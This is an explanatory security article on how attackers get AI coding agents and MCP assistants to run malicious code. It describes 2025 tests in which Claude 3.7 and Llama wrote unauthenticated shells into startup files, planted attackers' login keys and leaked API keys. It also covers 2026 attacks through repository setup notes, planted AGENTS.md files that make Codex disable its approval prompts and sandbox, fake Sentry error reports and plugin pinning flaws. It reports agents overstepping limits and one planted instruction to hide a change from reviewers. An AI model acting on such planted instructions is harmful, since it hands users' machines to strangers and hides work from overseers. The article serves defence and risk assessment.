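# Malicious code execution through an AI agent's file and shell tools

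## How an agent's file and shell tools reach the computer

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can read a folder, edit a document or start a program, and then choose its next step based on the result. Malicious code execution through an agent happens when an attacker gets the agent to run the attacker's commands on the user's computer, or to change the computer so that those commands run later. The attacker often needs neither a stolen password nor a software flaw, because the agent already has legitimate access and the attacker only has to influence how the agent uses it.

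Agents usually get that access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before then, developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have adopted the protocol, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a fund under the Linux Foundation.

In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application the user works in, such as the desktop assistant Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. In most setups, the model runs in its maker's data centre, and the host exchanges text with it over the internet. The host passes the model's tool calls to tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to the host. Despite the name, a tool server is often a small program on the user's own laptop.

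### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user has connected Claude Desktop to the file server that the MCP project publishes, and asks which files in the downloads folder have to do with work. The Model Context Protocol project suggests this very request in its setup guide. What follows is roughly this:

1. The host asks the file server what tools it has. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, meaning a specification of the arguments it accepts.
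2. The host sends the model the user's question, along with the tool list, the earlier conversation and the host's own standing instructions.
3. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments (here, the folder to look in). Nothing has happened on the computer yet.
4. The host decides what to do with the call. It can show the user an approval prompt, consult an allow rule that the user stored earlier, or send the call straight on.
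5. The file server receives the call, asks the operating system for the contents of the folder and returns the file names as text. If something goes wrong it returns an error message instead.
6. The host adds this text to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either answers the user or proposes another call.

A long task repeats steps three to six many times. Many coding agents also have file and shell tools built into the host. For these tools, the host performs step five itself, without a separate server, and the other steps are the same.

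Step four is important because the model only produces text, and the host acts on it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined this step in Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. It compared the model's output with what the host then did, and found that the hosts did not independently check the tool's identity or its arguments. When the model picked a tool name that remained in the conversation, hosts tried to call the tool even though it no longer existed on the server. By default these hosts ask the user to confirm each call, as the specification recommends, but they also offer a mode that runs calls without asking.

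### Whose rights the server uses

Windows, macOS and Linux assign rights mainly by user account. A program that a user starts can normally open any file the user can open, use the network and start other programs, which inherit the same rights. Local tool servers start this way. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the part of the specification that governs local connections, the host launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The procedure involves no separate login and does not narrow the server's rights.

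The setup guide for the file server says that the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually." The guide also has the user list the folders that the server may open, and the server's own code applies this restriction before it calls the operating system. If that code has a bug, or if the user installs a different server with no such restriction, the server can use the full rights of the user's account.

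Those rights usually do not allow replacing parts of the operating system, which takes an administrator's password. They do cover the user's documents, the browser's saved sessions and the keys used to log in to other machines, and few attackers would need more. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists arbitrary code execution with the host's privileges among the risks of a local server. It recommends that hosts start such servers in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Hosts may not follow this recommendation, so a user who has not checked should assume that the server can do anything the user's account can.

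### Shell tools and file tools

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. A shell tool passes it a command that the model has written, and the command runs as soon as the call goes through. Even an agent with no other tools can therefore do nearly everything that the user account running the shell can do, such as deleting a folder or downloading a program and leaving it running in the background.

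File tools can do less than shell tools. The MCP project's file server has tools that read, create, move and rename files and search through folders, but none that starts a program. An attacker who controls a file tool can still do immediate harm, such as reading a password file or overwriting a thesis, but needs another program on the computer to run code.

Most of the figures cited for how many tools can change things, rather than only read, come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on something outside the agent, and human checkers agreed with 81% of its labels. Of the published tools, 36% were action tools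 and about half only read data. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period.

That last figure is a share of downloads, and reading it as "65% of agent tools" is wrong by a wide margin. The download data cover 3,854 of the servers. They count installations, whether or not anyone used the tool, and credit each installation to every tool on the server. "Action" is also a broad label that includes sending an email or clicking through a website, and browser and computer-control tools drove most of the growth. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24% in a chart caption, but the paper consistently gives 27%.)

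Stein also found that 11,174 of the servers, or 58%, had at least one action tool. This number is probably more useful to someone assessing a particular server, since one action tool may be enough for an attacker.

Counts of file and shell tools vary widely with the method. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted tools by the main purpose given in their descriptions and classed 6.1% as file access and 5.0% as terminal execution. The security vendor Reco reported that, of 500 servers, exactly half could run shell commands and more than 80% could read or write local files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*. Reco sells protection against such risks, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. But much of the gap arises because the paper counted tools and Reco counted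 servers. Stein's servers averaged about nine tools each, so a type that makes up 5% of all tools could still appear on nearly half of all servers. A tool whose main purpose is converting images may also write files, which a count by main purpose leaves out.

### Why writing a file can amount to running code

Computers run many files without anyone asking them to at that moment. A program looks in a fixed place and follows the instructions in the file it finds there, so anyone who can write to that place can choose what the program does next.

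| What the file tool changes | What acts on it later | When |
|---|---|---|
| A startup file | The terminal, login session or program it belongs to | The next time the user opens a terminal, logs in or starts that program |
| A scheduled job | The system's scheduler | At the set time, often repeatedly |
| A build script | The tools that compile, test or install a software project | The next time someone builds the project |
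| The agent's own configuration | The host | At its next start, or sooner if it watches the file |
| A login-key file | The service that admits remote users | Whenever the holder of a listed key connects |

People use startup files to set up their terminals, and installers often add lines to them. A line added by an attacker sits among the legitimate ones and runs with the user's rights every time the terminal starts. Build scripts pose a different problem because they belong in the project folder, the one place a coding agent has to be able to write. The agent may then run the altered script itself while testing its work.

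An agent's configuration file names a program for each local tool server, and Claude Desktop starts these programs whenever it launches. Anyone who can add an entry can therefore have the host start a program of their choice. This doesn't always require a restart, since Li and Gao list a change in the configuration file among the events that make hosts reload their servers. In some agents the configuration also holds allow rules, so an edit there can switch off the approval prompts for later actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) catalogues where common agents keep these files, usually in the user's own profile, where any program running under the account can reach them. It also notes that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for modifying an agent's configuration.

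A login-key file lists the keys whose holders can log in remotely without a password. It contains no code, but adding one line gives another person access. This works only if the computer accepts remote logins and the attacker can reach it over the network, which rules out many home laptops but few servers.

All of these are hard to catch because of the delay. At the time of the tool call, the user sees a request to edit a text file. The code may not run until days later, when a program the user trusts reads the file as part of its normal work. The agent may no longer be open by then. So when a product describes its access as "files only", it still matters where it can write.

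### Lasting access and planted instructions

In security, persistence is a change that lets an attacker's code or access outlast the session. A standard example is a line added to a startup file, which remains after the agent closes and even after the computer restarts.

An unauthenticated shell service is a process that gives a shell to anyone who connects over the network, without checking their identity. Whoever finds it can do whatever the account running it can do. Combining such a service with persistence is worse than either alone, because a startup file that launches the service will open the computer again each time the user comes back to it. In 2025, researchers got AI assistants to open a computer to remote access through changes of this general kind.

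A tool server can become such a service through carelessness, with no attacker involved. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey of servers on the public internet, distinguishes servers by connection type. Remote networks cannot reach a local server that communicates over standard input and output. Any machine on the internet can reach a server that listens on the web unless its operator adds access controls, and authentication is optional in the specification. The survey reports that scans had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. Many of those will offer nothing dangerous, and some will require credentials, but any that offers a shell tool without requiring credentials is such a service.

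An outsider can also influence what the agent does. In step six of the tool call, the result went back to the model as text, in the same conversation as the user's question. If the agent reads a web page, an email or a downloaded document, that text enters the conversation the same way. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such content, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need to access the user's computer or talk to the agent, and the user may have asked only for a summary.

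### Five places to stop a harmful call

The protocol does not stop a harmful call by itself. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out the weakness of this arrangement, citing the project's own admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Protection depends on what the makers of the model, host and server have built, and on how the user has configured them.

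The model has the first chance to stop an action, because it can refuse to propose it. If the host shows an approval prompt and the person reads it, the person can then reject the call. An automated check can replace or supplement the person's review. Some hosts compare the call with fixed rules, and others pass it to a permission classifier, a separate model that decides whether the action may run. Next, the tool server can reject a call that falls outside its own limits, such as a write to a folder that is not on its list of allowed folders. Finally, the operating system can block the action even if every earlier stage allowed it, provided that someone has confined the server to less than the account's full rights.

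The model, the person and the automated check all have to judge the purpose of a call, and an attacker can try to mislead each of them about it. The limits set by the server and the operating system depend on which file or connection the call would use, whatever its stated purpose. However, these limits can miss an attack that writes code now for another program to run later. For example, a call can add malicious commands to a startup file, and a terminal outside the tool server's sandbox will run them when it opens the next morning. The sandbox can prevent this only by blocking the write.

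## The 2025 tests in which assistants opened a computer to remote access

In April 2025, about five months after MCP was released, Radosevich and Halloran reported in *MCP Safety Audit* that AI assistants would add an attacker's command to a startup file if someone asked them to. Both worked at Leidos, an American defence and technology contractor. Later studies of attacks through MCP often start from their examples and sometimes oversimplify what the original transcripts show.

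### The models, the tool servers and the attacks

Radosevich and Halloran tested two models. They used Claude 3.7, Anthropic's newest model at the time, in the Claude Desktop app on a Mac. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's open model, ran on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The researchers sent requests to Llama through an API, and a command-line program connected the model to the file server.

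The tool servers were standard ones from the MCP project's public collection. Besides the file server, the tests used a Slack server, which could read and post messages in that workplace chat service, and a server called Everything, which is meant for developers to test the hosts they are building. One of Everything's tools prints environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include secret keys. The remaining server, Chroma, searched documents using a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning even when they don't contain the user's exact words.

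None of these servers had a shell tool, so an attacker's code could run only after the model wrote it to a file that another program would read.

They defined three types of attack:

- **Malicious code execution:** an attacker inserts malicious code into the user's system files.
- **Remote access control:** an attacker immediately gains remote access to the victim's computer.
- **Credential theft:** an attacker uses access to files or environment variables to extract secrets, such as the keys with which programs identify themselves to online services.

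In these tests, the malicious code execution attacks also gave outsiders remote access, because the inserted code opened a shell to them. The code ran only when the victim next opened a terminal. The remote access attacks used the login-key file and did not have to wait for the victim to open a terminal, but they worked only if the computer accepted remote logins from outside.

### Direct requests to Claude

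The simplest tests involved no hidden instructions. The researchers typed the request into the chat, as the user would. They published six such exchanges with Claude:

| What the request asked for | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| A listening shell in the startup file, with the command encoded | Decoded the command, explained the danger and refused |
| A listening shell in the startup file, in plain text | Warned of the danger, then added the line |
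| An outgoing connection that hands over a shell, in the startup file, in plain text | Refused, and refused again when the user pleaded |
| Remote access for an outsider | Refused on security grounds |
| Remote access for an outsider, in another version | Carried out the steps without mentioning security |
| A new login key, in a curt request | Created the file, then gave security advice |

The encoded request used numeric codes in place of letters. Claude decoded them, explained that the command would give a shell to anyone who connected, and declined to add it. Claude gave a similar warning about the plain-text request, but then found the startup file, read it and added the line at the end, with a comment describing it. Every new terminal would then start an unauthenticated shell service. When Radosevich and Halloran opened a terminal as the victim, the attacker's side gained access to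 the computer.

*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) gives the usual summary of this pair, that Claude refused the attack when it was encoded and performed it in plain text. But the third exchange in the table was also in plain text, and Claude refused twice, even after the user claimed to face an angry boss and the loss of a million dollars. The encoded and plain versions of the listening shell also differed slightly in their wording and in details of the command. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers on different tries. One published exchange of each kind can't show which difference mattered, or whether any did.

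The pair does show that Claude can recognise a danger and still carry out the request. It identified the risk in both replies, but in one it made the edit anyway. The login-key exchange is similar, except that Claude created the file first, then remarked that the key looked incomplete and advised the user to accept keys only from trusted sources.

### Direct requests to Llama

Llama also added the listening shell to the startup file, in one case after writing that such a command can be used maliciously. It carried out the requests for remote access and for secret keys without raising any concern.

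Llama refused when the request openly stated a bad purpose, such as hacking someone, stealing information or adding a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer). According to Radosevich and Halloran, such a phrase was the only difference between the requests that Llama refused and those it completed. Real attackers have no reason to state their purpose, so a refusal that depends on such phrases gives very little protection. Halloran later used the term "falsely benign" for attacks that request a harmful action in ordinary language, without the words that usually trigger a refusal.

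Some of these results are less serious than others. In one credential-theft test, the user asked Llama to find the lines in a file of tokens that mentioned two AI companies, and Llama displayed them. The file was in the user's own folder, and the keys appeared only on the user's screen. This is a normal use of a file tool, and a model that refused it would frustrate developers. People also add login keys to their own machines for good reasons, and the text of such a request doesn't show whether the person typing owns the computer or is someone else using it. The listening shell is a clearer failure, since hardly anyone has a good reason to start one automatically with no password.

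All the direct tests, on both models, also required someone to type into the user's own chat. Radosevich and Halloran rated the general threat as low for that reason, though higher in shared offices and other communal settings. Even there, a person at an unlocked computer could often open a terminal and make the same change by hand, so the assistant mainly removes the need to know how. The direct tests are therefore better evidence about the models than about a likely route of attack. A remote attacker would have to deliver the instructions another way.

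### Instructions in a stored file: RADE

Radosevich and Halloran's answer was an attack they named Retrieval-Agent Deception, or RADE. It is a form of indirect prompt injection that works through document search:

1. The attacker alters a publicly available file, adding instructions tied to a particular topic.
2. The user downloads the file.
3. The user adds it to a vector database, perhaps along with many other documents.
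4. The user asks the assistant about the topic. The search returns the planted passage, and the assistant acts on it.

There may be a long gap between the download and the harm, because the file does nothing until someone asks about the right topic.

The researchers demonstrated RADE twice, both times with Claude. In each case, the user asked Claude to search the database for information about MCP and carry out whatever actions the search returned.

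In the credential-theft demonstration, the planted text concerned keys for two AI companies. Claude ran the search, then used the Everything server to print the environment variables and found both keys. Its reply described the planted instruction as a security monitoring feature. After failing to post in a Slack channel, it sent a direct message to a person named in the planted text. The message exposed the keys to more people than its recipient, because the Slack app involved notifies everyone in the organisation.

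This depended on the configuration that Radosevich and Halloran published, in which they had passed the keys to the Everything server themselves. That server has a tool that can print those keys. Someone who installs only a file server doesn't have this combination. But many tool servers need a key to reach an online service, and users commonly supply it through an environment variable, so the general risk isn't confined to the test server.

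The other demonstration ended in remote access. The planted text contained a request for a new login key, and Claude used the file server to create a login-key file containing the attacker's key. The attack needed only two servers, one to find the text and one to write the file, and neither was malicious or had to malfunction.

### Instructions on a web page: TRADE

RADE works only if the user downloads the attacker's file, so a careful user has some chance of avoiding it. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, May 2025) introduced a version without that step, called Total Retrieval-Agent Deception (TRADE). The attacker posts the instructions on a web page, and the user asks the assistant to read the page and store its contents.

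Halloran's page was a recipe for vegan black bean chili with the attacker's instructions at the bottom. He again used Claude Desktop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and connected the Chroma server, the file server and Puppeteer, a server that controls a web browser. The user asked Claude to add the page to a vector database and later searched that database for information about MCP. The recipe had nothing to do with MCP, so a user would hardly expect the search to return it.

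In the first demonstration, Claude read the page, noted nothing suspicious and stored all of it. When the user asked about MCP, Claude deleted the existing login-key file and wrote a new one with the attacker's key. An owner who normally logs in remotely with a key could notice the change because that key would no longer work, but the attacker could already have logged in by then.

The second demonstration targeted the startup file. Claude found the passage suspicious and left it out of the database, so the search returned nothing about MCP and the attack failed as designed. Claude then went back to the web page to look for the missing text and found it. It explained that the command could give someone remote access, but added it to the startup file because the user had given permission to perform any returned actions.

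That permission matters a great deal in judging these results. In a typical indirect prompt injection, the user has asked only for something harmless, but here the user told Claude in advance to act on whatever it found. Claude should still have stopped at an instruction to open the computer to strangers, but it had some basis for thinking the user wanted the instructions followed. Some people give agents such permission, for instance when they ask a coding agent to follow the installation steps on a project's web page, but many never would. Neither paper compares runs with and without it.

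A later benchmark, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested retrieval injection, an attack based on RADE, on ten models. The tool was harmless, but the data it retrieved contained the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeded in 20% of cases on average. The rate was 75% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 40% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 30% for GPT-5 and zero for five of the models, including Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmark used its own tasks and attack goals, so these aren't success rates for RADE itself. A zero also doesn't prove that a model resisted the attack, since a model that handles tools badly may fail at the attacker's task too. But the rates vary so much between models that two successes with Claude 3.7 are weak evidence of how another model would behave.

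### The whole home folder

The file server's access to the user's entire home folder did as much as the model's behaviour to make the file attacks possible. The configurations in both papers' appendices give the server this access, and the Llama sessions also began with access to the whole home folder of a test account. Besides the user's documents, a home folder contains the startup files and the login-key file that the attacks changed.

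The Model Context Protocol setup guide uses a narrower example that gives access only to the desktop and downloads folders. It advises users to grant access only to folders they are comfortable having Claude read and modify. The startup and login-key files are in neither folder. With that configuration, and a file server that enforced its limits correctly, the attempts to edit them would have failed even if Claude had agreed to every request. The Slack theft could still have happened, because Claude took the keys from environment variables and didn't need the file server.

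The home-folder setting is plausible, since someone who wants help with documents scattered across the computer could easily choose it. The tests show what can happen with this configuration, but the risk is different for a reader who has given the file server only one project folder. Radosevich and Halloran include restricted folders among their remedies, which come from a scanner they built to look for weaknesses in tool servers.

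Claude Desktop's approval prompts are another check. The plain-text startup-file attack used four calls to the file server, which listed the allowed folders, searched for the file, read it and edited it. If the app asked about each call, as the guide describes, a person could have denied the edit. Radosevich and Halloran don't discuss approval prompts, and in their tests the person at the keyboard wanted the attack to succeed, so the tests don't show whether a real victim would have read the prompt and stopped or clicked through it.

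### Why the authors did not want to rely on refusal

Radosevich and Halloran concluded that nobody should rely on a model's guardrails alone to prevent these attacks. Guardrails, as they used the term, included the refusals a model learns in training and, for a model such as Claude that users reach through a company's service, any filters the company applies to requests and replies.

The paper describes individual demonstrations and gives no count of failed attempts, so it can't show how often Claude 3.7 would have added the listening shell. One clear case is still enough to establish that refusal isn't guaranteed, and a single success can give an attacker control of the computer. The refusals in the same tests also support the paper's argument. Someone who tries an obvious attack, sees the model decline and decides that the setup is safe may have learned only that the model declines that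 wording. The paper warns that this sort of direct testing can create a false sense of security.

Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to the model on the company's own platform now fail. The 2025 results don't show whether its successors are vulnerable or safe, but later tests give little reason to think that the problem ended with Claude 3.7. In his 2026 study, Halloran found that none of five open models refused more than 35% of falsely benign requests before he added further protection. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that attacks succeeded in 92% of code-execution trials and 89% of remote-access trials, though they used their own scenarios.

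Radosevich and Halloran still wanted models to refuse harmful requests. They argued that tool server developers should also work out what an attacker could do with the tools and design the server to prevent it, so that a harmful request can fail even when the model agrees to it.

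## How an attacker's instructions reach the agent

In the 2025 demonstrations of RADE and TRADE, the user told Claude in advance to carry out whatever instructions it found. Between June and October 2026, security researchers described four cases that did not need such broad permission. In three of them the developer was doing routine work, and in the fourth the developer did nothing.

A way in is any place where someone other than the user can put text or code that the agent will later use. To list the ways in for a particular setup, go through everything the agent reads or installs and ask four questions about each item:

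- Who controls the content? The owner of a service may not be the only one who can write to it.
- What does the user do to bring the content to the agent?
- What turns the content into action? Usually it is a shell tool, but a file tool or the host itself can be enough.
- What does the attacker gain?

### A repository the agent is asked to set up

Developers publish code in repositories, which are folders of source files that usually come with notes on how to install and run the program. Getting an unfamiliar program to work can be tedious, so it is a natural job for an agent.

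eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated such an attack on 25 June 2026. A developer downloads a repository that the attacker controls and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get it running. Claude Code follows the setup notes using its shell tool, which leads it to fetch and run code that the attacker has stored in the domain name system, the internet's address directory. That code opens a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's computer to the attacker that lets the attacker run commands on it.

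The attacker then has the developer's account. According to Tom's Hardware, this gives them access to keys, code, documents, browser sessions and passwords, and they can also install something more permanent.

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the repository itself contained no malicious instructions or code, but also mentions prompts hidden in it. Both descriptions are probably true in a sense, since the notes direct the agent but contain nothing that looks like an attack. Someone who inspected every file before starting would have found no malware, because the harmful part arrived only during setup.

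This was a proof of concept with one agent, so it shows that the chain can work, but not how often it would. A hurried developer who followed the same notes by hand might have had the same result. Claude Code was following what looked like normal installation steps, so an update can't fix the problem the way it would fix an ordinary bug.

Giving the agent a more limited task doesn't necessarily block this route. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, built a proof of concept in which they asked agents to analyse an untrusted codebase for security purposes. An attacker could still run code on the machine through the agent.

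Attackers can also add malicious code to a familiar repository. *Miasma Worm*, an article by Antunovic on a security vendor's blog, describes an attack on 5 June 2026 in which attackers used a contributor's compromised account to add one malicious change to a Microsoft repository. Opening the repository in an AI coding tool was enough to trigger the code, without anyone installing a package. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours.

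Many coding agents ask the user whether to trust a folder before loading its settings, but they may ask only once. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI could load changed settings from an approved project without asking again. In the inventory, the people who control a repository therefore include everyone who can change it later and anyone who steals one of their accounts.

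### An instruction file the agent loads by itself

Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests. The file is usually plain text and named AGENTS.md, which Codex and Cursor read. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md when the folder has no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). The agent loads the file when it starts in the folder, even if the user doesn't mention the file or know it is there.

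*Markdown Is the New Executable* (Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, 22 October 2026) describes a real attack on a customer of Forever Security, which published the report and sells monitoring for AI agents. An AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder contained an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. A coding agent tried to install it, but Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

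Nobody knows how the file got there. Weizman and Samet showed one possibility, a web page that saves a file to the Downloads folder under a name the page chooses. They call this silent, which slightly overstates it. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that when the news site BleepingComputer tried their test page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, the developer must then start an agent in that folder, perhaps to tidy it up or to work on something new.

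The researchers ran the file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine to see what it would have done. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, quotes a success rate above 90%. Most of those runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The figure therefore measures how often Codex carried out the instructions, not how often the malware would have done damage. David reports that the campaign behind the package targeted Windows computers, whereas the planted file relied on a macOS feature, so it isn't clear how much harm this file could have caused.

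The settings change registered a new tool server for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in every later Codex session, including those in unrelated projects. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not undo this. The file also contained instructions for Codex to start a second session with the approval prompts and the sandbox turned off.

The document's dullness seems to have helped the attack. It was 13 kilobytes long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the malicious instructions near the end. Markovic says Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

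Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. In it, they requested a small settings change, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The change redirected Claude Code's requests from Anthropic to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token, which works like a temporary password. The server could then answer in place of the real model and send back commands to run. Published accounts all give a success rate of about half, but they differ on what it measures. Markovic applies the figure to the settings change and David to the leaked token, while *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) applies it to code execution.

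Forever also estimates how many people are at risk. About half of its customers had a coding agent running in the Downloads folder. Those customers are companies, and a company may be counted because of a single employee, so this doesn't mean that half of all developers work that way.

Weizman and Samet wrote that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" because an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed. Neither company commented, though both advise people to start agents in a project's own folder. But OpenAI probably could change something in Codex. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Mindgard argues that users should approve the content of a project's settings, and approve it again when it changes. If Codex applied that rule to instruction files, it would have to ask about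 a new one in Downloads.

A software library can also write such a file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, describes a malicious library that checked whether it was running under Codex. If so, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. Even a developer who was careful about instruction files could have lost control of one by installing the library.

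### The output of another connected tool

An agent also reads whatever its tools return. Tenet Security demonstrated an attack through this route in June 2026 and called it agentjacking. The attack used the MCP server for Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps.

A website that uses Sentry has to include in its code a credential that lets visitors' browsers send error reports. Anyone can read that credential in the page's source and use it to submit a report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* describes how an attacker submits a false error containing what looks like advice on fixing it. When a developer asks the agent to deal with recent errors, the Sentry server returns the report, and the agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

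The company that owns the Sentry account doesn't control this content, even though the agent receives it through the company's own system. The Sentry server only returned text, and the agent did the damage by running commands. An assessment of each tool separately would probably judge a read-only tool harmless, but if the agent also has a shell, a stranger's text returned by that tool can lead the agent to run commands.

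Tenet found 2,388 organisations that were exposed to the attack, though not necessarily victims of it. In controlled testing, more than 100 agents acted on the errors Tenet injected, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Because the agents that acted belonged to real organisations, these tests are stronger evidence than a demonstration on the researchers' own laptop.

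Sentry acknowledged the report but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible" at the platform level. It has a point, because an error report has to contain text from other people's computers, and Sentry can't reliably tell a hostile suggestion from a useful one. Attackers can therefore keep using this route until users change their own setup. The same reasoning applies to a support inbox, a shared document or any other tool that returns text from outsiders.

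### A plugin or package the agent installs

A plugin for a coding agent is a bundle that may include written instructions, scripts and tool servers. People usually install plugins from a marketplace. Red Hat (2026), a software company, warns that no component of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that each one gets all of the user's permissions. Users approve the plugin once, when they install it, and cannot approve its scripts and servers separately.

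A tool server also gives the model a description of each tool. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats these descriptions as trusted context, so whoever writes them can steer the model. The publisher of a tool server is therefore a possible source of instructions even if the server's code is clean.

Pinning is one safeguard against a plugin that turns malicious. A reviewer checks one exact version of the code, and the marketplace records its 40-character identifier. The agent should then install only that version. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this safeguard. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked what they received. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository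 could exploit the way the version-control system looks up names and supply different code. The agent would then report a normal installation of the reviewed version.

Sakis (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell* that when automatic updates are on, the new code arrives without the user doing anything. The host fetches and installs it, so the model may never have a chance to refuse.

The attacker needs control of a plugin's repository, a requirement that AIR's term "zero-click" omits. Getting that control may not be difficult. AIR's earlier work found 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR's estimates deserve some caution because it sells protection for agent add-ons and mentions that customers of two of its products were safe. There is little doubt that the flaw exists, because two of the affected companies changed their software.

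*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The fix is small. After downloading the code, the agent compares the code's identifier with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

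These updates restore pinning only for people who use it. A month before AIR's disclosure, Red Hat described plugin updates with no pinned version, where the user gets whatever code is in the repository at the time of the update. An attacker who takes over such a repository can send users malicious code without using Plugin4Shell.

Ordinary software packages belong in the same part of an inventory. Agents routinely install them to get a program working, and a package may run code during installation or when the program loads it. The harmful item in the Forever case and the library in NVIDIA's example were both packages.

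### How ordinary steps add up to an attack

Each attack combined the user's permissions with content that an outsider could influence. Security researchers have long called a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. The agents did not need to break into anything, because Claude Code was allowed to install software, Codex could edit its own settings, and the Sentry server was supposed to return error reports.

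The individual steps of these attacks look innocent because they also occur in ordinary work. An agent doing its job may read setup notes and then run an installation command, and it takes the same two actions in the 0DIN attack. The attack differs in who wrote the notes and what the command eventually fetches, neither of which is visible in the actions themselves. Tenet makes a similar point about agentjacking, in which every step was authorised.

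The 0DIN, Tenet and Forever attacks all relied on a model acting on text it read, so a model less likely to act on such text might have stopped them. Plugin4Shell instead replaced code without the model seeing the change, so anyone who treats the whole problem as prompt injection will overlook software updates as a route of attack.

### A worked inventory for one laptop

Suppose a developer maintains a small open-source project on a laptop. Her coding agent has a file tool restricted to her projects folder and a shell tool that runs under her account with no sandbox. She has also connected the agent to the project's public issue tracker, where users report bugs, through a local tool server that can read issues and post comments.

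| Way in | Who controls the content | What the developer does | What turns it into action | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Anyone who can post on the tracker | Asks the agent to fix a reported bug | The shell tool, or the file tool if the change affects code she will run | Her account, or a hidden change to the project |
| Another project's setup notes | Its owners and anyone with a stolen contributor account | Asks the agent to get it running | The shell tool | Her account |
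| Instruction file in a project | Contributors, and any program that can write there | Starts the agent in the folder | The shell and file tools | Her account, and influence over later sessions |
| Instruction file in Downloads | Possibly any website she visits | Starts the agent in that folder | The shell tool | Her account, and a lasting change to the agent's settings |
| Packages the project uses | Their maintainers | Asks the agent to build or test the project | The installer or the program, started through the shell tool | Her account |
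| The tracker's tool server | Its publisher | Installs or updates it | The server's own code, or the model if the tool descriptions mislead it | Her account and the key to the tracker |

She has no plugins. If she installs one, it needs its own row, with the repository's owner in the second column.

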